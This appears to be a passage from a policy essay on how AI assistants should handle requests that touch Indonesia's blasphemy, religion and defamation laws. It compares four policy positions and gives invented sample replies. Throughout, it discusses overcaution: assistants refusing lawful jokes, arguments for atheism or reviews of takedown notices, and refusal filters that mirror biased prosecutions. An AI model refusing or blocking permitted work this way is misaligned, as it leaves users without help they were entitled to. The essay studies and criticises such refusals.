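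The unrelated jokes serve as a control, because an assistant may refuse slightly more requests from one place for reasons that have nothing to do with religion. If it refuses 30% of the religious jokes from Jakarta and 10% from Melbourne, but 6% and 4% of the unrelated jokes, the effect of interest is (30 − 10) − (6 − 4), or 18 percentage points. Detecting a rise from 10% to 20% takes roughly 200 different requests in each condition. Repeating one joke 200 times would show only how the assistant handles that joke. With 200 religious requests, 200 unrelated ones, three locations and three languages, each assistant would need to give 3,600 answers, which a university team could afford.

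Raters should record more than whether an assistant refused, because it might write the joke, write a blander one, add a warning, change the subject or decline. The DeepSeek study shows how much a simple count of refusals can miss. Raters shouldn't know where a request came from, and they should come from several religions, given how often the Indonesian annotators disagreed.

Indonesian lawyers would check any legal statement against the current text of the law and record the date. They would catch an assistant that writes the joke but cites the repealed Article 156a, and one that refuses because of a ban that doesn't exist. They would also give credit for a correct explanation of the law, which could count as unsafe under the IndoSafety questions.

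The researchers should separately record whether the assistant said what it left out and why, and compare this with the company's promises. Two assistants with the same refusal rate could differ widely on this measure.

A difference between the cities wouldn't prove that a company had decided to apply Indonesian law. The model might have learned to associate Indonesia with blasphemy cases from news stories in its training data. Repeating the test after each new release, and after changes in the law, would help to distinguish between these explanations. If refusals from Jakarta fell within days of the Criminal Code's amendment in 2026, someone had probably edited a filter or an instruction, because an association learned from old news would take much longer to fade.

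## Should an assistant behave differently in different countries?

Nobody minds when an assistant quotes prices in rupiah for a user in Surabaya and in dollars for one in Sydney. The dispute is about speech that one country punishes and another protects. There are four main positions, and each leads to a different response to the joke about Jesus's hair:

| Position | What a user in Jakarta gets | Closest holder |
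|---|---|---|
| Follow local law | A refusal, if the provider thinks the joke is punishable | Indonesia's communications ministry |
| One standard everywhere | The same joke as a user in Melbourne | Human rights bodies that reject blasphemy laws; apparently no large provider |
| Restrict on order and disclose | The joke, unless a valid order covers it, in which case a notice | OpenAI, in part |
| Answer and warn | The joke and a sentence about the legal risk | Anthropic's approach allows it but doesn't require it |

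No single position works for every law. For speech about religion and politics, an assistant should normally answer with a warning, and its provider should restrict an answer only when a specific order requires it. There are a few orders a provider should refuse.

### The case for each position

A foreign bank in Jakarta follows Indonesian banking law even when its managers think the law is foolish, and an AI company earns money from the same customers. In June 2026 the communications minister, Meutya Hafid, argued that a country with 230 million people online must have its own AI rules, according to Antara News' *Minister highlights urgency of specific AI laws for Indonesia* (2026). She cited World App, which the government blocked in 2025 over its collection of biometric data. She had been surprised by how many people flocked to sell scans of their eyes, which shows that users don't always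 protect themselves. Indonesians can also vote out a government that sets bad limits, which they can't do with the people who write OpenAI's policies.

One argument for a single standard everywhere is equality. A Catholic in Medan and a Catholic in Melbourne have the same right to laugh at their own religion, and it seems unfair to give one of them a worse answer because of an IP address. UN Secretary-General António Guterres reaffirmed in 2024 that blasphemy laws are incompatible with human rights, according to Humanists UK's *Choose human rights, not blasphemy laws* (2024). A single standard also gives governments nothing to bargain over, and the provider doesn't have to guess where its users are.

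People who think providers should wait for a government order before restricting content point out that officials never apply a vague speech law to most of the speech it might cover. A provider that guesses what the law forbids will therefore censor more than the government would. An order makes an official take responsibility for the restriction, and a notice tells users they have something to challenge. OpenAI promises the notice but doesn't wait for an order, because its rule covers whatever the law requires. The Global Network Initiative, whose members have included Google and Meta, asks companies to interpret government demands narrowly.

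Answering with a warning treats the user as an adult. She knows her followers, her neighbours and how much risk she is willing to take far better than the assistant does, and she is the one who would go to prison. Lawyers also explain the danger and let the client decide.

### What the international standards require

Indonesia ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights through a 2005 statute, without a reservation to its articles on religion or speech. Article 18 protects the freedom to have or adopt a religion or belief, and allows states to limit only how people manifest it. Article 19 protects opinions absolutely, but allows states to restrict expression only by law and only where necessary to protect other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, public health or morals. Article 20 requires states to prohibit advocacy of religious hatred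 that incites discrimination, hostility or violence.

The UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the Covenant, interprets Article 19 in *General comment No. 34* (2011). It considers blasphemy laws incompatible with the Covenant unless the speech amounts to the incitement described in Article 20. Even then, a law may not favour one religion over another or believers over non-believers, and it may not punish criticism of religious leaders or doctrine. The government must show "a direct and immediate connection" between the words and the threat. General comments carry a lot of weight with lawyers, but they don't bind states as the Covenant does.

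Some lawyers think the Committee went too far. Cox (2020) argues in *Justifying Blasphemy Laws* that the Covenant itself allows restrictions to protect public morals. It does, but the Committee replies that these restrictions can't be based on the principles of a single tradition. That reasoning doesn't rule out a law that protects several religions equally.

Article 20 depends on what counts as incitement. In October 2012 a group of experts meeting in Rabat, Morocco, adopted a plan of action with a six-part test, which the UN human rights office published in OHCHR's *Informe anual de la Alta Comisionada de las Naciones Unidas* (2013). The plan cites a definition of hatred and hostility as "intense and irrational emotions of opprobrium, enmity and detestation", which a joke about hair doesn't come close to expressing. Speech should meet all six parts before a court treats it as a crime:

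| Part of the test | What a court considers | What an assistant knows when someone asks for a joke |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Whether the social and political climate made harm likely | Very little about the mood in Medan that day |
| Speaker | The person's standing with the audience | Usually nothing; she may have 12 followers or 442,000 |
| Intent | Whether the speaker meant to incite; recklessness isn't enough | Only what the user reveals |
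| Content and form | How provocative and direct the words are | The whole text |
| Extent | How public the speech was and how many people it reached | Nothing, because she hasn't posted it yet |
| Likelihood | Whether there was a reasonable probability of action against the group | A guess |

OHCHR's *Threshold test on hate speech now available in 32 languages* recommends its six-part hate speech test to social media companies. The test suits them better than an assistant, because a platform can see who posted something and how far it spread, while an assistant reliably knows only the content. An assistant can still recognise the worst requests, since a pamphlet that names an Ahmadi mosque and urges readers to burn it tonight contains enough context to judge it. But it can't use the test to confirm that a joke is safe to post.

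The Covenant binds states, while the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights set non-binding standards for companies. Under Principle 23, companies should comply with all applicable laws and respect human rights wherever they operate. When the two conflict, companies should "seek ways to honour" human rights principles as far as they can, and be able to show what they did. Both supporters and opponents of following local law can therefore cite Principle 23.

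Companies also have more choices than obeying or defying a law. BIICL, a British legal research institute, lists complying in a different way, challenging the law in court, delaying, "responsible non-compliance" and leaving the country. Companies may get little help from their home governments. Global NAPs' *Guiding Principle 23*, an archived survey of 19 countries' plans on business and human rights, describes only Norway's plan as including a contact for companies when a foreign government's demand seems to conflict with international guidelines. The American plan doesn't mention the principle.

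These standards don't condemn every Indonesian speech offence equally:

| Offence | Relevant standard | Does the offence meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 300 and 301: hatred of a religious group | Intent to incite and a real risk of harm | Partly; the 2026 amendment limits it to hatred of people, but it requires no risk of harm |
| Article 302(1): inciting someone to have no religion | Equal treatment of believers and non-believers | No |
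| Articles 1 to 3 of the 1965 law: "deviant" teaching | No punishment for comment on doctrine | No |
| Article 218: insulting the president | No heavier penalty because of who the target is | No; the maximum is twice that for ordinary written defamation |
| Article 433: defamation | No prison sentence | No |

A provider that treated all of these rules alike, as "Indonesian law", would comply with either too many of them or too few. Article 300, the offence closest to international standards, also overlaps most with providers' own bans on hateful content.

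### Indonesia's reply

Article 28J of the Indonesian constitution allows the law to limit rights in order to protect the rights of others and to meet just demands of morality, religious values, security and public order in a democratic society. Most of this resembles Article 19 of the Covenant, but the Covenant doesn't mention "religious values", which is an important difference.

The Constitutional Court relied on this provision in January 2025, when two men with no religion asked for the right to say so on their identity records. MKRI's *Court* (2025), from the Court's own news service, reports that the judges called the 1945 Constitution a "godly constitution". In their view, Indonesia is neither a religious state based on one faith nor a secular state that separates religion from government. Justice Arief Hidayat said that having a religion is "much more appropriate than not having one",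 and that limits on the freedom to have none are therefore proportional.

This reply to the Committee is better than critics sometimes allow. The Court bases the state on values that it thinks all religions and beliefs share, so the rule about a single tradition doesn't obviously defeat its argument. Indonesia isn't unusual in wanting some latitude here. The European Court of Human Rights gives governments a "margin of appreciation", or room to decide sensitive moral questions, and in 2018 it let stand an Austrian woman's fine for disparaging the Prophet Muhammad. The UN Committee rejects that approach to freedom of expression. But the Court's reply doesn't justify openly treating atheists as less deserving. Article 28I of the same constitution also lists freedom of religion among the rights that nobody may limit under any circumstances. The nine law students who challenged Article 302 rely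 on Article 28I, among other articles, and the Constitutional Court of Indonesia reports that one of them follows a minority religion.

The other half of the reply is about peace between religions. When the Court upheld the 1965 Blasphemy Law in 2010, Justice Akil Mochtar warned that scrapping it without a replacement could "trigger conflicts in society" (Hapsari, 2010, *Court upholds Blasphemy Law*). *MK rules religious blasphemy law constitutional*, published by Indonesia's largest Muslim organisation, Nahdlatul Ulama, on its website NU Online, reports that the judges thought the law necessary for religious harmony. The plaintiffs replied that the judges had mainly feared a public backlash. One plaintiff, Abdurrahman Wahid, had led Nahdlatul Ulama for 15 years before he became president of Indonesia, so the dispute wasn't simply between religious people and secular activists.

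Religious organisations also worry about speech law. According to Bagir, at a meeting in October 2022 the Indonesian Council of Ulama (MUI), a national body of Muslim clerics, proposed keeping the Blasphemy Law with some changes. Some participants also wanted a provision against the "criminalisation of ulama", apparently because they understood that a law against offensive preaching can be used against preachers.

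The international standards have support outside the West, though some Indonesians would dismiss them as Western. The Cairo Institute for Human Rights Studies and another Egyptian group joined ARTICLE 19's brief against the law, *Judicial Review of Law Number 1/PNPS/1965 Concerning the Prevention of Religious Abuse*. Governments are divided. In July 2023 the UN Human Rights Council voted 28 to 12, with 7 abstentions, for a resolution condemning religious hatred, which Indonesia supported, according to Komnas Perempuan's *Diskusi Publik Resolusi PBB A/HRC/RES/53/1 tentang Menentang Kebencian Berbasis Agama* (2023). A provider therefore can't honestly tell the Indonesian government that its global content policies reflect a worldwide consensus.

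### Does a vote in parliament settle the matter?

The democratic argument for following local law is serious. Clerics, women's groups, lawyers and legislators fought over the Criminal Code for years, and Bagir describes the result as a compromise. A company that ignores the Code overrides that compromise without having taken part in it, and its belief that the law is unjust gives it little mandate to do so.

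But Indonesia's Constitutional Court can overrule parliament. Articles 240 and 241 of the Code, on insulting the government, took effect in January 2026. In April a legislator, Rudianto Lallo, told the Court that the articles separate constructive criticism from insult and make punishment a last resort, according to MKRI's *House Talks Criticism vs Insult Against Govt, State Institutions* (2026). Edward Hiariej, the deputy law minister, told the judges that the Code doesn't prohibit criticism in the public interest, VOI reports. The Court struck the articles down on 28 August.

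Several law students brought the case, and the judges agreed with them that the provisions could discourage people from speaking. The judges said institutions "do not possess feelings", according to Reuters' *Indonesian activists hail ruling to strike down ban on insulting government* (2026). An assistant that had applied those provisions would have refused constitutionally protected speech for nearly eight months. If the provider had fine-tuned the assistant to apply them, it might still be refusing that speech now.

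Trial judges disagree with prosecutors too. In March 2026, a Jakarta court acquitted four activists of inciting riots during the August 2025 protests. The judges said the law shouldn't be used to limit free expression, according to Uli's *Court finds activists not guilty of inciting August riot* (2026). An assistant that had treated the prosecutors' indictment as a statement of the law would have been stricter than the court.

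A supporter of following local law can fairly answer that a statute binds everyone until a court strikes it down, and that companies can't disregard one because they expect that to happen. This argument holds for a clear duty, such as registering a service, but it is much weaker for a speech offence, which applies to the speaker and usually doesn't specify what a writing tool must refuse. The provider breaks no rule by waiting for an order from an authority with the power to issue one. The August ruling may also change less than it seems to. Usman Hamid of Amnesty International Indonesia told Reuters that it "won't matter much", because most recent cases used defamation or incitement provisions in another law.

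The 1965 Blasphemy Law has a weaker democratic claim than the Code. Sukarno issued it by decree five years after dissolving the elected parliament. In 2022 an elected parliament chose to keep Articles 1 to 3, which gives them some legitimacy. But by then the Constitutional Court had reviewed the law four times and recommended in every ruling that parliament revise it, according to Komnas Perempuan's *Pernyataan Sikap Komisi Nasional Anti Kekerasan terhadap Perempuan* (2022). A provider could reasonably give these articles less deference than a provision that parliament has recently drafted, debated and narrowed.

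### Whom do the laws protect?

Religious minorities in Indonesia need protection. On 27 June 2025, people attacked a Christian student retreat in Sukabumi, West Java, and just over a week later others opposed the building of a Protestant church in Depok, according to *Komnas Perempuan condemns religious intolerance incidents in Sukabumi and Depok* (Trikarinaputri, 2025). An assistant shouldn't write leaflets supporting either action if they stir up hatred of Christians. It doesn't need an Indonesian rule for this, because OpenAI's global policy already forbids such content and Article 20 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights would support a ban in any country.

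Police and prosecutors have often used the religion offences against the people who need protecting. Crouch (2015) writes in *Law and Religion in Indonesia* that a growing number of religious minorities have been prosecuted for insulting Islam. CRCS UGM's *Jalan Panjang Menuju Kebebasan Beragama atau Berkeyakinan* reports that victims in religion cases often become the suspects, and attributes this to unequal power between majority and minority, men and women, and officials and ordinary people. The Rabat experts thought this pattern was common around the world, with real incitement going unpunished while vague laws are used against minorities.

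The women's commission, Komnas Perempuan, has made the most direct Indonesian case against blasphemy laws. In 2022 it argued that religion isn't a legal subject and can't represent itself in court, so the law should protect believers. It also argued that disagreements about doctrine call for dialogue unless they involve hate speech or incitement. In 2023 it said that large public support or identity politics had forced some blasphemy verdicts. According to WWRN's *Blasphemy law violates women’s rights*, the commission also sees a particular danger for women, and told the Constitutional Court during the first review of the Blasphemy Law that followers of unrecognised sects and beliefs had reported discrimination.

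A provider that measures legal risk by past prosecutions can unintentionally copy the bias in enforcement. Suppose it builds a filter that refuses a joke when similar jokes have led to prosecutions. Most past defendants in religion cases under the ITE Law were members of minorities accused of insulting Islam, so the filter would refuse jokes about Islam most often and jokes about small religions least often, since insulting them rarely leads to prosecution. An Ahmadi could then easily get jokes about the Ahmadiyya but would struggle to get one about the clerics who condemn it.

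A warning based on the same history would also treat religions unevenly, because posting a joke about Islam probably is more dangerous than posting one about another religion. But the warning would be accurate, and the assistant would still write the joke. It could also mention that enforcement has fallen more heavily on minorities such as Ahmadis.

Applying one global standard avoids that bias but can miss local dangers. A phrase that looks harmless in San Francisco may be well known in West Java as a call to attack a particular community. That is a reason to have Indonesians help apply the global rule against incitement, but it doesn't require a separate rule on what Indonesians may say about God.

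### Is it safer to refuse or to warn?

The best argument for refusing is that a joke isn't worth the risk of 34 months in prison. A user who asks for a funny line may not know that someone could report her for it, and refusing removes the danger, at least from that line. Many providers would also rather refuse unnecessarily than see a customer put on trial.

Refusals protect few of the people they turn away, though. In the earlier hypothetical, refusing all 95,000 people in Indonesia who ask for a joke about religion stops the 1,900 who would publish a punishable one and needlessly turns away the other 93,100. If the assistant instead writes the joke with a warning, and half of the 1,900 decide not to post it, the warning prevents 950 risky posts and turns nobody away. The other 950 still post, but they know the risk.

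This works only if the warning is good. If it frightens half of the other 93,100 into giving up too, it suppresses 46,550 harmless uses, which is a less visible form of censorship. Attaching "You could go to prison for this" to every joke about a priest would probably have that effect. The assistant should instead explain, briefly and accurately, what the risk depends on, such as whether the post is public and whether it attacks a group of believers. This is more useful than a paragraph of article numbers. Assistants still make mistakes about local law, so a warning could also mislead people by overstating or understating the risk.

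Providers should also take seriously the objection that a warning in a chat log is evidence that the user knew about the risk, and investigators may be able to obtain the log. It would then be harder for her to claim that she never imagined the joke could offend anyone. The harm is probably small, because the religion offences depend on what she meant to express and publish, and ignorance of the law is rarely a defence. It is still a reason to keep the warning factual and avoid phrases like "this is hateful", which would give a prosecutor an opinion about her intent.

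Warning the user doesn't protect other people who are at risk. If a man asks for an invented accusation against a named neighbour, telling him that defamation is a crime leaves the neighbour unprotected. The same is true of requests for fake nude images or incitement. The assistant should refuse such requests in every country, whichever law applies.

### A private answer is mostly a conversation

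The case for having assistants follow local speech law closely depends on treating their answers as something like publications. A reasonable argument for doing so is that if 100,000 people ask about the Ahmadiyya and get much the same reply, the provider has reached as many readers as a newspaper. A slant in that reply could influence public opinion without any public post, and perhaps without anyone outside the company noticing.

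The newspaper comparison works for bias but poorly for offence. Each user asked a question, and the offended neighbours whose complaints usually start a blasphemy case never see the reply. Its reach, which the Rabat test calls "extent" and counts among its six parts, is close to zero. Indonesian law is similar, since its main speech offences require publicity or an intention to publish. The newspaper argument is therefore a good reason to demand accurate and balanced replies, but whether a reply is legal is a separate question.

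The Covenant offers a stronger argument because it lets states restrict expression under some conditions, but never opinion. The UN Human Rights Committee holds that freedom of opinion includes changing one's mind at any time and for any reason. A student who spends an evening asking an assistant whether God exists is working out what she believes, not campaigning. A rule that allows the assistant to present only one side comes uncomfortably close to controlling what she thinks, even if the Constitutional Court is right that the state may favour religion.

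The situation is different when an assistant itself posts publicly. Grok's public replies on X are publications, so a provider has good reason to apply stricter rules to them than to a private chat in the same city. It would be odd to extend a local restriction on those posts to the student's conversation.

### Blocks and the next government's demands

A provider that refuses on principle to follow a local restriction may be blocked in the country, as Grok was for three weeks. Under the Committee's standards, a restriction should target specific content, and a general ban on a site or system is incompatible with the Covenant, so blocking an entire assistant over a religious joke would be hard to justify. But even while an unjustified block is in place, a nurse in Kupang can't use the assistant to translate a drug label.

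Counting lost requests favours compliance. Pakistan blocked YouTube for about 40 months after Google left up *Innocence of Muslims*. If Indonesia blocked an assistant for that long, users would lose as many requests as they would in about 167 years under a filter that stopped 2% of them, and 2% would be a lot for a filter to stop. This comparison treats every request as equally important, so the case for refusing an order has to rest on what kind of answers people would lose, or on what happens in other countries.

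The bigger worry is that once a provider has built a filter for religious speech in Indonesia, other governments will cite it when they ask for their own. Pakistan, where the penalties for insulting the Prophet include death, can ask for a similar filter, and Thailand can ask for one covering speech about its king.

Social platforms set a precedent long ago for behaving differently in different countries, which somewhat weakens the objection to assistants doing the same. Several European countries ban Holocaust denial, although the UN Human Rights Committee objects to laws that punish opinions about historical facts. A provider that obeyed such a ban but ignored Indonesia's ban on promoting atheism would therefore need to justify the difference to the Indonesian government. It might be able to do so on the principle of protecting people from hatred, which it can apply in both Europe and Indonesia.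 In 1996 the Committee accepted a French conviction for Holocaust denial because it protected Jews from antisemitism.

Requiring a specific order also limits the damage. A general promise to follow local speech law invites every government to pass a broader law and leave the provider's lawyers to decide what to censor. If the provider waits for a written order, an official has to name the material, cite a provision that is in force and sign it. The provider can then publish how many orders it receives from each country. This doesn't stop a determined government, but it makes restrictions slower, narrower and easier to contest. MR5 already requires a ministry's removal request to include a legal analysis.

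Refusing to comply also sets a precedent. If American assistants become unavailable in Indonesia, or their makers ignore its courts, the government has a stronger reason to steer people towards domestic models, whose makers have not promised to notify users of restrictions. Users could then face more restrictions and know less about them.

### Orders that a provider should refuse

A valid and specific order can still be wrong. Komdigi could order a provider to stop its assistant from writing leaflets that invite Muslims to join the Ahmadiyya, citing the 1965 law and the 2008 decree. The order would be specific about the material and rest on statutes that the Constitutional Court has upheld. It would also stop members of a small minority from explaining their faith in their own words, which the Covenant protects and which hurts nobody.

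A provider in this position should try other options before it complies or leaves Indonesia. It could ask Komdigi to limit the order to leaflets for public distribution, and keep answering questions about Ahmadi beliefs. It could also challenge the ministerial regulation in the Supreme Court. A challenge to the underlying statute would have to go to the Constitutional Court, where three had failed by 2018 (Pratiwi 2021, *Rethinking the Constitutionality of Indonesia’s Flawed Anti-Blasphemy Law*). If these efforts fail, withholding the leaflets in Indonesia with a clear notice is probably better than withdrawing the whole service, because an Ahmadi could still write a leaflet by hand and use the assistant for other tasks.

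However, a provider should refuse an order for the names of everyone who had asked for such a leaflet, even if Komdigi blocks the service. Under the Guiding Principles, companies should treat the risk of contributing to gross human rights abuses as seriously as a legal duty, and give priority to harm they couldn't later put right. A provider can't take back a list of Ahmadis once the police have it, whereas it can lift a filter the day after a court strikes down the law behind it.

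## How should an assistant answer specific requests?

An assistant should help with seven of the eight requests below and refuse only the one for a post urging hostility to a religious minority. The four positions on local speech law agree on four of the requests. They disagree on the other four: a sympathetic account of the Ahmadiyya, the case for atheism, a joke about a prophet and a takedown notice.

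We first assume that the user is an adult in Indonesia who uses the provider's own app and plans to publish only the joke and the hostile post. The legal entries apply the law's current wording to these invented requests. Courts have had less than a year to interpret the new Criminal Code, so some entries are much less certain than others.

| Request | Legal elements met or missing | Typical provider policy | How certain is the law? |
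|---|---|---|---|
| Explain the blasphemy articles | No hostility or incitement | Allowed | Very |
| Summarise scholarly criticism of a scripture | Concerns a text, not believers; Article 300 exempts objective or scholarly accounts that avoid hostile wording | Allowed | Fairly |
| Set out Ahmadiyya beliefs sympathetically | The 1965 law requires public promotion, which is missing | Allowed | Fairly; much less so if she publishes it |
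| Give the case for atheism | Article 302 requires public incitement, which is missing | Allowed | Fairly; much less so if she publishes it |
| Write a joke about a prophet to post | Public, but hostility to believers is probably missing | Allowed if it doesn't demean believers | Not very |
| Draft a complaint to the anti-corruption commission naming an official | Accuses a person, but the intention to make it public is missing | Allowed, but not with invented accusations | Fairly |
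| Write a post urging hostility to a religious minority | Public, hostile and aimed at a group | Banned | Very |
| Assess a removal notice with a four-hour deadline | Assessing the notice is no offence; the post itself may be | Usually allowed | Depends on the post |

Some of these entries depend on small changes in the law's wording. The old exemption covered accounts that were objective, matter-of-fact and scholarly, according to the official note quoted in a petition to the Constitutional Court (Mahkamah Konstitusi). Under Indonesia's 2026 adjustment law, an objective account no longer has to be scholarly, so the exemption could cover a high school student's objective summary of criticism of the Quran's textual history.

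The same law removed "hostility" from what Article 300 forbids people to incite, leaving violence and discrimination. A post urging readers to shun their Ahmadi neighbours would still be an offence, because the article separately prohibits expressing hostility.

Asking for a draft is also different from publishing one. Under the Republic of Indonesia's *Law Number 1 of 2023 on Criminal Code* (2023), preparing a crime is punishable only where the law expressly provides for it, and the articles on religion contain no such provision.

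The next table shows what each position would have the assistant do.

| Request | Follow local law | One standard everywhere | Restrict on order and disclose | Answer and warn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blasphemy articles | Explain | Explain | Explain | Explain |
| Criticism of a scripture | Summarise | Summarise | Summarise | Summarise |
| Ahmadiyya beliefs | Describe neutrally, without advocacy | Write the sympathetic account | Write it, unless an order covers it | Write it; warn her if she plans to publish |
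| Case for atheism | Give both sides, or refuse | Make the case | Make it, unless an order covers it | Make it; warn her if she plans to publish |
| Joke about a prophet | Refuse, if the provider thinks it punishable | Write it | Write it, unless an order covers it | Write it and warn her |
| Complaint to the commission | Draft | Draft | Draft | Draft |
| Hostile post | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
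| Removal notice | Advise removal if the post may be illegal | Advise removal only if the post breaks the platform's own rules | Check the order; if it is valid, advise withholding the post in Indonesia with a notice | Explain the options and risks |

### A sympathetic account of the Ahmadiyya

A provider that follows local law closely would want a neutral description. But a neutral description often differs only slightly from a sympathetic one. The sentence "Ahmadis believe that Mirza Ghulam Ahmad was a prophet who brought no new law" could come from an encyclopedia or from an Ahmadi explaining her faith to a neighbour.

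The new exemption for objective and scholarly statements applies only to the offence in Article 300, so someone who publicly promotes Ahmadi teaching can't rely on it against a charge under the 1965 Blasphemy Law. Her better argument is that she was describing a belief without asking anyone to adopt it, but a court might not accept that argument if her leaflet was warm and persuasive.

Refusing would also add to the pressure that minorities already face. *The Protection of Freedom of Religion and Belief under Indonesia's Criminal Code* (Syamsudin and Fernando, 2025) cites the Setara Institute, an Indonesian human rights group, which counted 180 incidents that violated religious freedom in 2020 and 171 in 2021. The assistant should give a full answer to a user who wants to understand one of these minorities, and add a warning if she says she will hand out the answer at a market in West Java.

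An order from the government would change this. Suppose Komdigi has told a provider to stop writing leaflets that invite Muslims to join the Ahmadiyya, and the provider has decided to comply in Indonesia while it challenges the order. A user asks for a friendly leaflet that explains Ahmadi beliefs and ends with an invitation. The assistant could reply:

> Ahmadis consider themselves Muslims. They pray five times a day, fast during Ramadan and follow the Quran. Mirza Ghulam Ahmad founded their movement in 1889 in Qadian, in northern India. Ahmadis believe he was the messiah Muslims had long expected. Most also regard him as a prophet, but one who served Muhammad's message and brought no new law. A smaller branch considers him a reformer. Other Muslims disagree strongly with the larger branch because they hold that Muhammad was the last prophet. Many Ahmadis sum up their outlook in the motto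 "Love for all, hatred for none", and they reject violence as a way to spread religion. I left out the invitation to join that you asked for because the communications ministry, citing the 1965 Blasphemy Law, ordered this service on 3 November 2026 not to write such invitations for people in Indonesia. The order doesn't cover questions about Ahmadi beliefs, so I can still answer those.

This reply states what was removed and why, as OpenAI promises to do in ChatGPT. Including the order's date, which is invented here, goes further than that promise, but it would help a lawyer find and challenge the order. The reply also keeps everything the order doesn't cover. A provider that refused the whole leaflet would apply a wider ban than the ministry asked for.

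### The case for atheism

If a philosophy student in Yogyakarta asks for the strongest case that God doesn't exist, for her own reading, the assistant should give it to her without a legal warning. Article 302 doesn't make a private argument a crime, and a warning would suggest a danger she almost certainly doesn't face. A provider that follows local law might give her both sides to be safe, but she asked for only one, perhaps because she has to argue against it in class.

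Publishing it is riskier. The exemption in Article 300 doesn't extend to Article 302, so the legality of even a scholarly essay depends on how a judge understands "incite". According to Bagir, Komnas Perempuan and a coalition of advocacy groups wanted to delete the ban on inciting people to have no religion and keep only the ban on force and threats. The drafters kept both bans. Bagir also says that a separate offence of spreading teachings contrary to Pancasila could limit religious freedom. Pancasila's first principle is belief in one God, so a hostile prosecutor might try to use that offence against an atheist campaign, though it is unclear whether this would work.

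An assistant can reduce the risk to a user who does want to publish by wording criticism of religion as an argument rather than a call to act. "The suffering of children is hard to reconcile with a good and all-powerful God" is much easier to defend under Article 302 than "Give up your religion today." If the assistant chooses the milder wording for legal reasons, it should tell the user, who may prefer to take the risk.

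### A joke about a prophet

The law doesn't clearly require a refusal, because a joke about Noah that doesn't target his followers should fall outside the amended Article 300. A provider that refuses anyway would be relying on past prosecutions or on a fear that judges will read the article loosely.

That fear is reasonable. The exemption wouldn't help, because a public joke is neither scholarly nor confined to the speaker's own circle, and few judges would call it objective. In an interview with CRCS UGM about the earlier wording, Asfinawati argued that the religion articles need a high threshold, but no law guarantees that the police will apply one.

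Under the fourth position, a user in Medan who asks for a joke about Noah to post on TikTok could get this reply:

> Noah spent years telling his neighbours that a flood was coming. They said they'd wait for the weather app. People in Indonesia have gone to prison for remarks about religion, and the Criminal Code punishes public hatred or hostility towards people because of their religion. This joke doesn't attack any believers, so I think it's lawful, but the wording of the law dates from January 2026 and I can't be sure how the police or a court would apply it. Anyone can report a post, and posting on a public account is riskier than sharing with a small group of friends. I'd also leave any comment about Muslims, Christians or Jews out of the caption. If someone threatens to report you, a legal aid office (LBH) can advise you. I've based this on the law as of December 2026.

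The assistant first gives the user what she asked for. It then adds a warning she can read in under a minute, explaining what the risk depends on and acknowledging the uncertainty.

If she asks for a joke about Muhammad instead, the legal analysis is the same, but past cases suggest that the practical danger is greater, and the assistant should tell her so. It shouldn't substitute a joke about Noah without telling her. A provider might decide that its models won't joke about Muhammad at all, but that rule belongs in its global policy, so that it also applies to users in Melbourne.

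### A removal notice with four hours to run

The user in this case works for a video platform. At 9 p.m. she receives a notice from Komdigi about a clip in which a woman calls a religious doctrine absurd. The notice cites Article 28(2) of the ITE Law and gives the platform four hours to comply. She pastes the notice and a transcript into an assistant and asks what to do.

The positions differ on what the platform should do with the clip, but under all of them the assistant should first check the notice. Article 28(2) no longer exists, and criticism of a doctrine probably isn't an offence under the articles that replaced it. The assistant should also check that the notice includes the documents MR5 requires. The four-hour deadline is doubtful too, since only the vague category of content that unsettles the public could justify it.

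The assistant could reasonably recommend that the platform reply before the deadline, point out that the cited article has been repealed, and ask for a valid legal basis. Missing the deadline could get the platform blocked, so its lawyer may decide to withhold the clip in Indonesia in the meantime and tell the woman who posted it why. Hiding one clip for a day does less damage than a block on the whole platform. If the ministry doesn't provide a valid legal basis, the platform should restore the clip.

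The assistant needs the current legal texts to spot the repealed article, and a lawyer should still make the decision.

Anthropic bans using Claude to identify content for a government to censor. Reviewing a notice that a platform has already received seems different from searching for posts to suppress, but a cautious model might refuse both. The employee would then have less than four hours to work out Indonesian law by herself, and she would probably just delete the clip.

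### If the user plans to publish

The complaint about a corrupt official changes most. If the user sends it to the Corruption Eradication Commission, it isn't defamation, because she isn't trying to make the accusation public. Knowingly making a false complaint is still an offence, so the assistant should work only from facts she provides. It can ask for dates, amounts and documents, and mark anything she has only heard from others.

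If she wants to post the complaint on Instagram instead, the four positions no longer lead to the same response. A provider that follows local law closely would refuse or remove the official's name. Under the second and third positions, the assistant would write the post from her evidence, and under the fourth it would also add a warning. Softer wording may not protect her. Under the official note to Article 433, an accusation can be defamatory even if the conduct it describes isn't a crime, so "he gives contracts to his cousins" can be defamatory without mentioning bribery. Under the same note, there is no offence if she acts in the public interest. A careful account of how the official spent public money has a good claim to that defence, though a court would decide.

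Daniel Winarta, a lawyer at the legal aid organisation LBH Jakarta, warned before the new Code took effect that people might become afraid to criticise the president or call parliament a council of traitors. The Constitutional Court has since struck down the offence of insulting state institutions, so the slogan about parliament is safer than he feared, though a named official can still complain of defamation. *Perjuangan Masyarakat Sipil Menghapus Pasal Berita Bohong yang Kolonial* (2024), from the journalists' alliance AJI, treats the alliance's constitutional challenge to the old false news and defamation articles as part of the defence of Haris Azhar and Fatia Maulidiyanti, the activists whom a Jakarta court acquitted in 2024.

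How long the user remains at risk also depends on the offence. For offences that require a complaint, such as defamation, a victim who lives in Indonesia must complain within six months of learning of the crime. For religious hatred online, prosecutors have 12 years, so a post from December 2026 could lead to charges as late as 2038. A warning could mention this, because few people who post a joke expect to be charged for it more than a decade later.

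### If the user is a minor

Children under 12 are not criminally liable under the Code. Officials can return them to their parents or place them in an education or mentoring programme for up to six months. A 15-year-old TikTok user can face charges, although the time limit for prosecuting religious hatred online is four years for them instead of 12.

The argument for answering with a warning depends on the user being an adult who can judge the risk. It is weaker for a 15-year-old, who may think mainly about what her classmates will find funny. If an assistant has good reason to believe that the user is a minor, it could write the Noah joke for her to share with friends but advise her plainly against posting it. It could also decline to add a caption and hashtags for a public account.

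Her age is a poor reason to withhold the other answers. She may need to present the case for atheism in an essay, or want a summary of Ahmadi beliefs because a classmate is Ahmadi. An explanation of the blasphemy articles is arguably more useful to her than to an adult, because she is less likely to know they exist.

### If the user is abroad

An Indonesian student in Melbourne who wants to make a mild joke about Noah has two rules to consider. Article 8 of the Code applies to what citizens do abroad only if it is also a crime in that country, and the joke isn't a crime in Australia. But Article 4, which covers online offences with effects in Indonesia, has no such condition.

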